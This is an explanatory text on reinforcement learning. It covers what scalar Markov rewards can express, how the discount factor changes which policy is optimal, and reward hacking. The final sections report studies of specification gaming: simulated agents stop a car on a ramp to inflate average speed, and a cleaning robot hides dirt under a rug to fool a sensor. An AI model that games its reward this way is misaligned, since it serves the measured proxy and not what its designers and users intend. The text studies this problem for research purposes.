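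By that standard, rewards can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. Suppose a taxi company scores policies on safety and punctuality. Policy X gets 10 and 0, Y gets 0 and 10, and Z gets 4 and 4. If the company judges each policy by its worse score, Z is best. With weights v and w, Z scores 4(v + w), while X and Y average 5(v + w), so for any positive weights at least one of them beats Z. The company could toss a coin between X and Y and average 5 on both measures, but every run would score 0 on one of them.

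Rewards also have difficulty expressing caution about risk. A designer may prefer a policy that reliably earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and otherwise nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists often model this preference by applying a function that flattens out, such as the square root, to the total. The sure 5 then scores 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66. An ordinary learner would act on this caution if a new reward could produce such a transformed total as its return, but Skalse and Abate prove that none can when γ is 0.5 or above. Any new return that ranks all histories as the old one did must be the old return rescaled or shifted, which leaves the agent as willing to gamble as before. The proof covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions. In a particular environment where the agent never revisits a state, a suitable reward may exist, but finding it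 takes detailed knowledge of that environment.

The last category is modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do rather than what it does. An example is "you should always be able to return to the start". In any one environment that the designer fully knows, a reward can express this task by penalising the places with no way back. But no single reward works in every environment, because those places change with the layout. Designers may want such instructions for robustness. If a training simulator understated the risks, a robot that avoids places from which it could easily slip into danger has some protection.

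### What memory can repair

Many of these failures disappear if the state includes more of the past. The Markov property is a requirement on how the designer describes the state, so a defender of the reward hypothesis can fairly reply that the description left out too much.

| Aim | What to add to the state |
|---|---|
| One cup of coffee only | Whether the agent has already poured a cup |
| Lamps of different colours | The colour of the other lamp |
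| Caution about the total | The total so far and, with discounting, the step number |
| Always being able to return | Whether a way back exists |

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example in which a little memory makes a large difference. An agent chooses each day between work and play. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. The agent values each plan by adding the two discounted totals. Playing forever is worth 1.00, working forever 3.00, playing for one day and then working 3.20, and playing for two days and then working 3.18. So the agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. The next day it faces the same choice, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, the worst of the four options.

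The preferences break temporal γ-indifference because a day's delay halves the value of play but reduces the value of work by only a tenth, so no single discount factor fits both. Pitis proves that when objectives have different discount factors, no Markov reward on the original states can combine them consistently. Adding one number per objective to the state, to track its current weight, solves this. After the first day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Working from then on scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while playing for another day first scores 0.25 for play plus 2.43 for work, or 2.68, so the agent starts working.

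The drawback of consistency is that the preferences of the first day now govern every later day. Pitis suggests letting old preferences fade gradually, but leaves open how to choose the combined discount factor, which is a question of values rather than mathematics.

Adding memory can also make learning impractical. If ten steps are possible at any time, there are 10²⁰ histories of twenty steps, far too many to learn about one by one. Adding memory works well when a few numbers summarise what matters. Reward machines use this idea by tracking progress through a task with a small set of memory states. According to *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they can express orderings like the one in the lamp example, and so can linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. But in an environment without chance,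 temporal logic can only divide policies that make no random choices into two classes, so it cannot rank three of them first, second and third.

A language model's state includes all the text so far, so a reward model can easily penalise a second cup of coffee. The lamp problem arises only when relevant information is missing from that text, such as an earlier conversation or notes that the model has condensed.

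A goal about the ability to return requires more than memory of the past. The designer must also add to the state whether the agent can return from where it is, and someone must work that out from a map of the environment. Richer states also don't help with goals that violate completeness, independence or continuity, because those conditions concern how the designer compares whole histories, however well the state records them.

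### Should a goal meet the other conditions?

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue that designers should replace the single reward number with a vector containing one number per objective. Silver and colleagues had written that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums miss balanced compromises, like the taxi policy Z, and strict priorities, such as safety before everything else. A vector would also help when aims change, because an agent that has learned about safety and punctuality separately can adapt almost at once to a new trade-off, while an agent trained only on their sum has to learn again.

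An agent with many aims can still fit the reward hypothesis. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that a fixed formula can combine an animal's drives into one number, and that if hunger matters more at some times than at others, the state can include the circumstances that determine how much each drive counts. Drives that act as minimum requirements are harder to combine, because a surplus elsewhere cannot make up for a shortfall in one of them.

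Strict priorities violate continuity. If safety always comes first, no gain in punctuality can justify any added risk of injury, however small. A reward can only approximate this rule. If the reward is 1 for arriving on time and −1,000,000 for an injury, the taxi will still accept an extra one-in-two-million risk of injury to arrive on time. Many people accept such risks whenever they travel, so the approximation may be closer than the absolute rule to what the designer really wants.

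Budgets give the critics a better example. Vector rewards can express more goals than scalar ones, but Bowling and colleagues note that the additional goals all break at least one of the five conditions. They show that limits on average spending can break independence. Suppose that plan A earns 5 and stays exactly on budget, plan B earns 10 but overspends by 1, and plan C earns nothing and saves 1. If average spending must stay within the budget, A is better than B. Then mix each with C by tossing a fair coin. The mixture with A earns 2.5 on average, while the mixture with B earns 5 and just meets the budget, so the mixture with B is better. The preference has reversed, which independence forbids, but it is hard to call the reversal irrational, since savings in one place make room for spending in another.

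Some attitudes to risk also break independence, as in the Allais paradox, the standard example. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair of options is the first pair with the same 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so independence requires the same choice each time. No utility function or reward can fit both choices. The square-root caution above does satisfy independence, and a reward needs only memory to express it.

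Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, cite this paradox but put more weight on doubts about completeness. Some values may not be comparable, such as happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and breakfast, yet a designer who writes a reward has to put them on one scale. Abel and colleagues ask the field to recognize what a reward rules out and to consider other ways of stating goals, but not to abandon rewards. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, treat Markov reward as one of many languages for goals, with the great practical advantage that algorithms can easily compute long-run values from it.

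### An argument from ethics

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) makes the strongest demand, that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a complete ranking of outcomes. The argument rests on impossibility theorems, including one by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist.

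Population A is a thousand people with excellent lives. In population B, these people are slightly happier, and there are also a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. B seems no worse than A, since nobody is worse off and the added lives are worth living. Population C is the same size as B, but everyone has the same welfare, just above that of B's worst-off group. C seems at least as good as B because it removes the inequality. In population D, everyone is slightly happier than in C, though their lives are still barely worth living, so D is clearly better than C. By transitivity, D is better than A. But most people also believe that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living. No complete ranking can satisfy all four judgements, because they form a cycle.

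Eckersley argues that this problem matters in practice for a system that allocates doctors' time or laboratory tests, because its decisions affect how long people live and how many children they have. Learning the objective from human judgements does not avoid the problem, because a reward model still ranks all outcomes by giving each a number.

Eckersley's alternative is a partial order, in which some pairs of options are neither ranked nor equal. He proves that at least two comparisons in such a circle must be left open, because if only one were, the others would settle it by transitivity. Another option is to attach probabilities to the comparisons, but in a circle of n judgements, at least one must then have a probability of 1/n or more of being violated, which is 25% for the four above. Eckersley also conjectures that powerful systems with uncertain objectives would be less inclined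 to disempower people.

The theorem applies to any complete ranking, whether it comes from a reward or a committee, so it doesn't show a defect specific to rewards. A designer who accepts one of the uncomfortable conclusions can still have a consistent reward. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a system while people disagree so deeply. But a partial order leaves some options unranked, so the agent has no guidance where the choice is hardest. He lists several responses, including doing nothing, asking a person and choosing at random, and admits none is ideal. Deep Q-learning picks actions by comparing a number for each, so it would need substantial changes to work with a partial order.

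### From existence to a written reward

Even when a goal meets all five conditions, the theorem guarantees only that a suitable reward exists, and a designer may be unable to write it down. The reward that gives 1 for every action matching the ideal policy is an extreme case, because the designer must already know the right action in every state to write it, which leaves the agent nothing to learn.

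Abel and colleagues' efficient procedure finds a reward for a task or reports that none exists, but it needs a full description of the environment and a list of the acceptable policies. Bowling and colleagues can build a reward from preferences alone, and the computing time grows only slightly faster than the number of possible pairs of observation and action. But the designer has to supply break-even odds for each pair, and if the observations are black-and-white images of just ten by ten pixels, there are already about 10³⁰ possible observations.

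Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will operate in may therefore be unable to choose a suitable reward.

Designers can learn a reward from people's comparisons instead of writing it by hand, but the learned reward may not match even preferences that everyone shares. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes earlier proofs that a linear reward model, which scores an answer by a weighted sum of its features, can rank answer b above answer a after optimal training, even though every annotator prefers a.

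Hand-written rewards can fail to produce the intended behaviour even in very small worlds. Abel and colleagues tested Q-learning on a four-by-three grid with a goal, a fire and a wall, where the agent slips sideways on 35% of its moves. They accepted only two policies, both extremely cautious near the fire. The agent quickly learned one of them with a reward their procedure computed for this task. It did not learn either with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, though the behaviour it settled on was close.

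## How does the discount factor change the aim?

After settling on a reward, a designer still has to choose the discount factor γ, and this can change which behaviour is best. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) distinguish problems where the discount describes something real, such as money losing value over time, from problems where nothing calls for a discount and designers add one because it makes the mathematics and the training easier.

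### What discounting makes easier

Besides keeping the return finite in an unending task, a γ below 1 helps value estimates to settle. Suppose two learners start with different estimates and both update them with the Bellman equation. They receive the same rewards, so they can disagree only about the value of the next state, which γ multiplies. With γ at 0.9, a largest disagreement of 10 falls to at most 9, then to 8.1, and eventually to almost nothing. An update with this property is a contraction, and it leads to the same values from any starting point. With γ at 1, nothing forces the disagreement to shrink. (Neural networks carry out these updates only approximately, so for them the guarantee is weaker.)

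Discounting also reduces noise in the return. If each reward has an independent random error with a variance of 1, the errors give the return a variance of 1/(1 − γ²), which is about 5 at γ = 0.9 and about 50 at γ = 0.99.

Discounting has the drawback of making the agent more short-sighted. An endless stream of equal rewards has the same discounted total as 1/(1 − γ) of them counted in full, and researchers call this number the effective horizon. It is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and one step at γ = 0, which some designers choose so that an overseer, instead of the agent, can judge the future. The horizon is only a rough guide because the weights fade gradually. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps hold 63% of the total weight, and a reward 500 steps away keeps about 0.7% of its value, so a reward of 150 at that distance counts for slightly less than a reward of 1 now.

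How long 100 steps last depends on how often the agent acts. They last ten seconds for a robot that moves ten times a second, and more than three months for a warehouse that reorders stock once a day. When γ is close to 1, small changes in it also matter a good deal. Going from 0.990 to 0.991 raises the value of a constant stream of rewards by over 10% (Pitis, 2019, *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*).

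### One environment, two best policies

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives a small example of an unending task. The agent's only choice is in the starting state, where it can go left for an immediate reward of 1 or right for a reward of 2 after five steps.

If the 1 arrives on the first step and the 2 on the fifth, four steps of delay separate them. Going right is then better when 2γ⁴ is greater than 1, so the preference flips where

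2γ⁴ = 1, or γ = (1/2)^(1/4) ≈ 0.84

(With five full steps between the two rewards, the equation would be 2γ⁵ = 1 and the preference would flip at γ ≈ 0.87.) If both routes lead back to the start after five steps, repeating either one forever multiplies its discounted value by 1/(1 − γ⁵). This multiplier is the same for both routes, so repetition doesn't change the discount factor at which the preference flips.

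| γ | One lap left | One lap right | Best policy | Its reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.82 | always left | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.31 | always right | 0.4 |

With γ at 0.8 and perfect estimates, a Q-learning agent goes left forever and collects half the reward it could. More training won't help because its Q-values are already correct for that γ. Designers often tune γ alongside settings that affect how the agent learns, such as the step size of gradient descent, but moving γ across 0.84 changes which policy is optimal.

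### When no policy is best everywhere

Naik and colleagues also have a more general objection. By the usual definition, the best policy has at least as high a discounted value as any other policy in every state. Suppose policy P is worth 10 in state X and 4 in state Y, while policy R is worth 6 in X and 7 in Y. Neither is better in both states. An agent with a table of all the states can act like P in X and like R in Y, and so do at least as well as either policy in every state.

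A neural network has far fewer weights than such a table has entries, so it may be unable to represent the combination. If it can represent only P and R, the definition doesn't determine which is better. P scores higher, by 7 to 6.5, if X and Y count equally, but R scores higher, by 6.7 to 5.8, if Y gets 70% of the weight. Naik and colleagues conclude that in unending tasks with limited networks, discounting ranks policies only partially, and there may be no best policy.

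A designer can restore a full ranking of policies by choosing how much weight to give each state. Many policy-gradient methods do this by maximising the expected discounted return from the states in which the agent starts. That makes sense for a game that restarts every few minutes. In an unending task, however, the agent may never return to its starting states, and Naik and colleagues think it makes little sense to rank policies by the return from those states.

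### Maximising the average

They prefer to weight each state by the share of time the policy spends in it. With these weights, γ has no effect on how policies rank. If the starting state is drawn with these weights, the expected reward at every step is the policy's long-run average r̄. The expected discounted sum is therefore r̄/(1 − γ), so the policy with the higher average also has the higher sum. In the two-choice example with γ at 0.8, going right scores 0.4/0.2 = 2 and going left scores 0.2/0.2 = 1. Q-learning still goes left at that γ because it compares the two actions only from the state where it has to choose.

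Average-reward methods aim at r̄ directly and need no discount factor. In Q-learning, the target r + γ max Q(s′,a′) becomes

r − r̄ + max Q(s′,a′)

where r̄ is the program's running estimate of the best average. Each step now counts by how far it beats or falls short of that average. In the two-choice example, the best average is 0.4. A lap to the right scores −0.4 four times and then +1.6, which adds up to 0. A lap to the left scores +0.6 and then −0.4 four times, or −1. Going left once therefore costs 1 point compared with going right, and the agent goes right.

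The average has its own weakness, because events that happen only a limited number of times don't affect it. A single loss of a million points doesn't lower the average over an endless future. The average can also hide differences in the timing of rewards. Schneckenreither (2020), in *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, describes two loops, one with rewards of 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, and the other with 0, 2, 0, 2 and so on. Both average 1 per step, although most people would prefer the first.

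The problem is worse for tasks that end, because if the agent stays in a final state forever without reward, every policy has an average reward of zero. Dewanto and Gallagher solve this by sending the agent back to the start after each episode, so that the average covers endless repetitions of the task. In two small environments, average-reward Q-learning with this change eventually performed as well as Q-learning on the undiscounted total reward, and reached that level faster.

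Few deep learning methods maximise average reward so far. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) adapts soft actor-critic to do so. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) presents a method that maximises average reward while keeping average costs, such as safety violations, below set limits. A standard formula for comparing two policies stops being useful as γ approaches 1, so Agnihotri derived a new bound from how the policies change the time spent in each state. The theory is also less developed. According to *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026), the average-reward Bellman update is not a contraction under any measure of distance. Even researchers who care about average reward may train with a discount. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) scores agents by average reward but trains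 them with discounted algorithms, which researchers understand better.

### How close to 1 is close enough?

This compromise relies on a result that the mathematician David Blackwell published in 1962. In any process with finitely many states and actions, some policy, called Blackwell optimal, is best for every γ from a critical value up to, but not including, 1. Such a policy also has the highest possible average reward, and Blackwell optimality can distinguish between policies whose average rewards are equal. In the two-choice example, the critical value is 0.84 and the Blackwell-optimal policy goes right. Of Schneckenreither's two loops, the one that gives its reward first is better at every γ below 1.

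A designer who knew the critical value could set γ just above it and use ordinary discounted methods. But the critical value depends on how long actions take to take effect, which the designer doesn't know beforehand. If the reward of 2 came 1,000 steps after the reward of 1, the critical value would be 0.9993 instead of 0.84. An agent that has not yet found the delayed reward cannot tell which of these two environments it is in. Dewanto and Gallagher found a critical value of about 0.83 in a grid navigation task. Even within one family of environments, the critical value changed with the number of states and the size of the rewards.

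Mathematicians can bound the critical value for a process they know. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) gives an upper bound that requires no assumptions about the structure of the process. Solving the problem with any γ above this bound yields a Blackwell-optimal policy. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) extends such bounds to two-player games.

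Setting γ extremely close to 1 slows learning, and the errors in learned Q-values tend to grow with the horizon. The differences between options also become small compared with their values. At γ = 0.99, Schneckenreither's loops are worth 100.5 and 99.5, and at 0.999 they are worth 1000.5 and 999.5. The gap stays at about 1, so an error of 1% in one estimate can hide it at 0.99, and an error of 0.1% is enough at 0.999. Schneckenreither therefore learns the average reward separately and subtracts it before comparing actions. This method found the best policy in all three problems tested, including one about which customers to admit to a queue, while standard discounted learning did not.

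### Reasons to discount anyway

A γ below the critical value can still produce a better agent. A learner with limited data can err because its γ favors the wrong policy or because its value estimates are inaccurate. Lowering γ increases the first kind of error but reduces the second. Dewanto and Gallagher cite a 2008 analysis by Marek Petrik and Bruno Scherrer, who argued that the reduction is likely to outweigh the increase when rewards are rare. An agent with a short horizon and decent estimates may then earn more reward, even over the long run, than one with the right horizon and poor estimates.

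In other cases, the discount is part of the problem itself. Suppose that after every step, someone shuts the robot down with probability 1 − γ. The robot then survives to collect a reward t steps away with probability γᵗ, so the expected undiscounted total before shutdown equals the discounted return. A γ of 0.99 means a 1% risk of shutdown per step, and the robot lasts 100 steps on average. This equivalence fails if the risk depends on what the robot does, because a single γ implies the same risk at the top of a staircase as in the middle of a room.

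People and firms may also prefer to receive rewards sooner. A γ of 0.95 per year corresponds to an interest rate of (1 − γ)/γ, or about 5.3%, and a company that can invest its profits at that rate should discount them. Removing the discount would then misstate what the designer wants. But researchers usually judge their agents by the undiscounted score over an episode, which suggests that in most of their tasks the discount is only a training aid. Dewanto and Gallagher ask whether it is ethical to run a system indefinitely on a policy that is suboptimal only because someone chose the wrong γ.

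### Discounts that vary from state to state

A fixed γ also links how bad a short delay is to how bad an endless one is, though a designer may want to judge the two separately. Pitis imagines an agent that walks along a cliff for ever, on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down a level but never climb back. The designer values staying on the high path for ever at 50, the middle at 0 and the low at 100.

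Suppose the best route down from the high path is worth 70, but only 60 if the walker takes one more step along the path first. With γ at 0.9, the reward for that step must be 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. Staying on the high path forever then comes to −3/(1 − 0.9) = −30, although the designer values it at 50. In Pitis's version, which also specifies the values of several routes down, the high path comes to −30 and the middle path to −20, which reverses the designer's order. No other fixed γ puts them in the right order.

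Pitis derives a Bellman equation from seven conditions on rational planning, in which the discount depends on the state and the action. The temporal γ-indifference axiom of Bowling and colleagues also lets the discount vary, but only between 0 and 1. Pitis allows it to exceed 1 for some states and actions, as long as rewards in the distant future eventually count for little. Setting a lower γ at the top of the staircase would also repair the shutdown model. Setting γ to 1 within an episode and to 0 at its end lets one formula cover both episodic and continuing tasks.

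A designer who keeps γ fixed can still choose rewards that give the best policy its correct value, but these rewards may misrank inferior policies, which training often produces. Research on varying discounts continues, for example in *AdaGamma* (2026), but a single γ remains the default.

### Discounting in language-model agents

Developers of language models mostly leave γ at 1. *EPO* (2025), for example, trains agents on simulated household tasks and science experiments with γ at 1 and a single reward at the end. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is possible because every answer has a finite length, so the sum of rewards cannot grow without limit. The problem of partial rankings doesn't arise either, because every attempt starts from a prompt and the average score over the prompts ranks any two models.

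In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained such agents with and without a discount to carry out tasks across several apps, rewarding each check that the result passed. At all three model sizes, the agents did better with γ at 1. The discount led them to take fewer turns and fail more of the hard tasks. Ma and colleagues also ran the rival method GiGPO with the same rewards and its default γ of 0.95. Its largest model completed 57% of the standard test tasks, against 75% for GRPO without the extra rewards, and they attribute the shortfall to the discount. A γ of 0.95 per turn gives a horizon of 20 turns, and a reward 40 turns away keeps 13% of its weight.

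For questions with short answers, a mild discount can be useful. With γ at 1, a correct answer scores the same after 200 words of reasoning as after 2,000. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) multiply the reward for a correct answer by γ once per token of reasoning. They prove that if γ is below 1 but close enough to it, the best available policy has the highest possible success rate and, among policies with that rate, the shortest successful answers.

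The discount factor γ may need to be very close to 1 to avoid favouring speed over accuracy. Suppose one policy succeeds 90% of the time with 1,000 tokens, and another 80% of the time with 200. Their expected discounted rewards are equal when 0.9γ⁸⁰⁰ = 0.8, or γ ≈ 0.99985. Below that, training favours the shorter but less accurate policy. Ayoub and colleagues found a suitable γ by trial, lowering it from 1 until accuracy in training began to fall. They could do this because they also had an undiscounted measure of success. On grade-school mathematics problems, their method shortened one model's answers from 218 tokens to 170 on average, with accuracy unchanged at 91%. When they discounted the final answer as well as the reasoning, the model sometimes dropped zeros from long numbers.

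*GEM* (2025) reports a similar effect in a game where the agent guesses a number between 1 and 50 and learns after each guess whether to go higher or lower. Smaller values of γ pushed the agent towards binary search, which halves the range each time and takes the fewest turns. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025), which also discounts turn by turn, calls the right γ crucial to its results. The discount helps in these cases because the designer wants speed as well as success, and a γ below 1 is one way to reward speed.

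### What an undiscounted episode leaves out

An undiscounted episode gives full weight to every step before it ends and none to any step afterwards. In effect, the turn limit replaces γ in setting the horizon, and the cutoff is abrupt rather than gradual. A coding agent whose patch passes all the tests on its last turn earns full reward, even if the patch makes the next month's work harder. Naik and colleagues call tasks with extremely long episodes "episodic in name only" and think researchers should treat them as unending.

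The limit can also change what the agent should do in its last turns. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that in basketball, a shot from beyond half court makes sense only in the last seconds. Likewise, an agent with two turns left may do best to gamble on a quick fix, since a careful one left unfinished earns nothing. If the agent learns to gamble this way in training, it may still do so in a job where it has another fifty turns.

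## How badly can optimising a roughly correct reward turn out?

Few designers can write down exactly what they want, so most train on a proxy reward that is only roughly right. Training searches for the policy with the highest proxy reward, and the result depends on which policies the search can reach. Suppose it can reach four. The table gives the proxy reward and true reward of each. The true reward is how well a policy serves the intended objective, and designers can seldom measure it.

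| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 2.5 |
| D | 10 | −5 |

A designer who has seen only A, B and C has good reason to trust the proxy, which ranks them correctly and has a correlation of 0.98 with the true reward. But D has the highest proxy score and the lowest true reward of the four, and including it changes the correlation to −0.93. A search too weak to find D would settle on C and do well. This is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target.

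### Which proxies are safe to optimise?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward, as with C and D. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy score can never lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe, as long as the robot just picks a set of rooms. Any set this proxy ranks higher includes at least one more of those two rooms, and cleaning the kitchen can only make up for one, so the owner may value the lower-ranked set equally but never more.

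Even this proxy fails once the robot can randomise its choices. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. Its average proxy score is 0.5 and its average true reward is 1.5. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both, so the proxy ranks it higher even though its true reward is lower.

Skalse and colleagues prove that in every environment, if the agent may use any policy, including randomised ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The argument is simplest for an agent that can pick a policy at random at the start and then stick with it. Two unhackable rewards share a best policy and a worst one, and mixing these in different proportions produces every score in between. Suppose policy X has the same proxy score as a mixture with 60% of the best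 policy, but the same true reward as a mixture with 40%. The mixture with 50% then has a lower proxy score than X and a higher true reward, so the proxy is hackable. For the proxy to be unhackable, every policy must therefore match the same mixture on both rewards, which means the two rewards rank all policies alike.

The result also holds for ordinary policies, which make a new choice at each step. It still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. Safe and informative proxies always exist for a finite list of policies, but a neural network that outputs probabilities can represent far more policies than a short list contains.

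Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. A proxy for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy would leave the dishes dirty and solve climate change, even though no one needs to worry that training will find that policy. The theorem shows that an imperfect reward alone can't give a designer a guarantee, so any guarantee has to come from limiting the policies or the optimisation.

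### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Optimising a hackable proxy often works well at first. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use geometry to explain why in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe each policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less according to γ. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action.

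If we treat the frequencies as coordinates, the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and its corners are policies that never choose at random. Each reward is a direction in this space. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy fastest.

In a two-dimensional version, a walker wants to go north but follows a compass that points north-east. In an open field, each metre walked north-east takes the walker 0.71 metres north. Then the walker reaches a wall that runs 22.5 degrees south of east. The only way to get further north-east is to follow the wall. Each metre along it brings 0.38 metres of progress north-east but takes the walker 0.38 metres south.

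North-east represents the proxy reward and north the true reward. Such a reversal is less likely when the angle between the two directions is smaller. It becomes more likely as training continues, because the proxy gain per metre falls each time the policy reaches a new face.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping in time. The designer has to know the largest possible angle θ between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops as soon as

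(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy direction)

The walker's θ is 45 degrees and the length is 1, so the threshold is 0.71. Progress north-east is 1 per metre in the field but 0.38 per metre along the wall, which is below the threshold, so the walker stops at the wall.

The rule protects against every true reward within the angle θ, so it can stop optimisation that would have increased the actual true reward. If the walker had wanted to go east, which is also 45 degrees from north-east, stopping at the wall would have given up 0.92 metres of progress for each metre along it.

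Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments, with randomly generated rewards and proxies at various angles to them. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, and the fall was less severe for short-sighted agents. The stopping rule always prevented the fall, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the designer underestimates the angle θ, the rule may not prevent the fall. The 19.3% figure is a poor estimate of how often this happens in practice, because designers don't choose their proxies at random.

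### Do more capable agents do worse?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, asked whether stronger agents are more likely to find policies like D. Their networks were tiny by today's standards, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. They wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulations: road traffic, COVID policy, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the number of weights in the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some settings they also varied the length of training, the precision of the actions or the quality of the observations.

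With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew:

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Sudden change in behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a merge | Yes |
| COVID policy | Leaves out political cost | Yes |
| Blood glucose | Counts health risk instead of the cost of treatment | No |

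In the second traffic case, the agent controlled a car joining a highway from a ramp. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other cars a little. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. That raised the average speed, because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, but the people in the stopped car never reached the highway.

In four of the five cases the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size, so a designer who extrapolated from smaller agents would have had little warning. The proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the cases where hacking occurred, so a correlation test wouldn't have helped much either. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector they tested performed close to chance, or worse, on at least one task.

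Larger networks didn't lower the true reward with the other four proxies. Longer training did lower it with one of them, a Riverraid proxy that penalised jerky movement too little, though the proxy and true rewards both rose at first. Another Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving without shooting. Larger networks generally flew better, so they also passed more checkpoints and scored more points.

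In a much simpler experiment, from October 2026, we can account for every unit of reward. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) trained a deep Q-network to control a cleaning robot on a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can pick up one patch at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover dirt with a rug. The proxy comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells with no visible dirt. The true reward is the number of patches that reach the bin.

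The robot can therefore cheat in two ways, by covering dirt or by picking it up and never delivering it. After 500 episodes of training on the sensor alone, the reading went from 20 to 23 out of a possible 24, and the robot delivered nothing. It had covered two patches and was presumably still carrying the third, although Osei's tally for this run includes only two.

For the fix, Osei subtracted 2 points each time the robot covered dirt, and 2 more if it was still carrying dirt at the end. The new agent reached the same sensor reading of 23, but covered nothing and delivered two patches. It ended the episode with one patch still in hand. These penalties work because of an exact identity:

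rise in sensor reading = patches delivered + penalised events

If a designer ended each episode after K penalised events, the rise in the reading could exceed the number delivered by at most K. This is a strong guarantee, but Osei could prove it only because the grid is so simple that every way to cheat is known.

The penalty accounts for only part of the improvement. The second agent trained for 800 episodes, and half of each training batch came from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's true reward fell back towards that of the first agent. Osei used only one grid layout, so the fix may not work on others.

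### Why a small average error offers little protection

Osei wrote the proxy by hand. When a reward model learns from human judgements instead, designers can measure its error on answers that people have rated. A low average error covers only the kinds of answer in the test data, so it may not hold once optimisation changes which answers the language model gives.

Suppose a language model's original answers are all equally good, and the reward model scores them correctly except for one in 100,000, which it overrates by 1.5 points. The average error is 0.000015 points. Training the language model with the KL penalty described earlier, with β at 0.1, multiplies the odds of an overrated answer by e^(1.5/0.1), or about 3.3 million. Overrated answers then make up 97% of the output, and the average error rises to nearly 1.5 points, though the reward model hasn't changed.

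In general, the average error after training can be as large as the original average multiplied by the largest factor by which training has made any answer more common. In this example that factor is 97,000. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) makes the related point that the usual measure of fit doesn't match the purpose of a reward model, because training uses the exponential of the model's scores.

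The same problem arises in tasks with many steps. A robot's reward model may be accurate in every room the robot has visited but badly wrong about a basement it has never entered. If the model overrates the basement, training will teach the robot to go there.

Benchmarks for reward models don't solve the problem, because they may be misleading when the answers they contain differ from those the policy produces in training (*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, 2025). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives length as an example. If people tend to prefer longer answers in the training data, the reward model may learn to score length highly, and the policy may then produce answers that are much too long.

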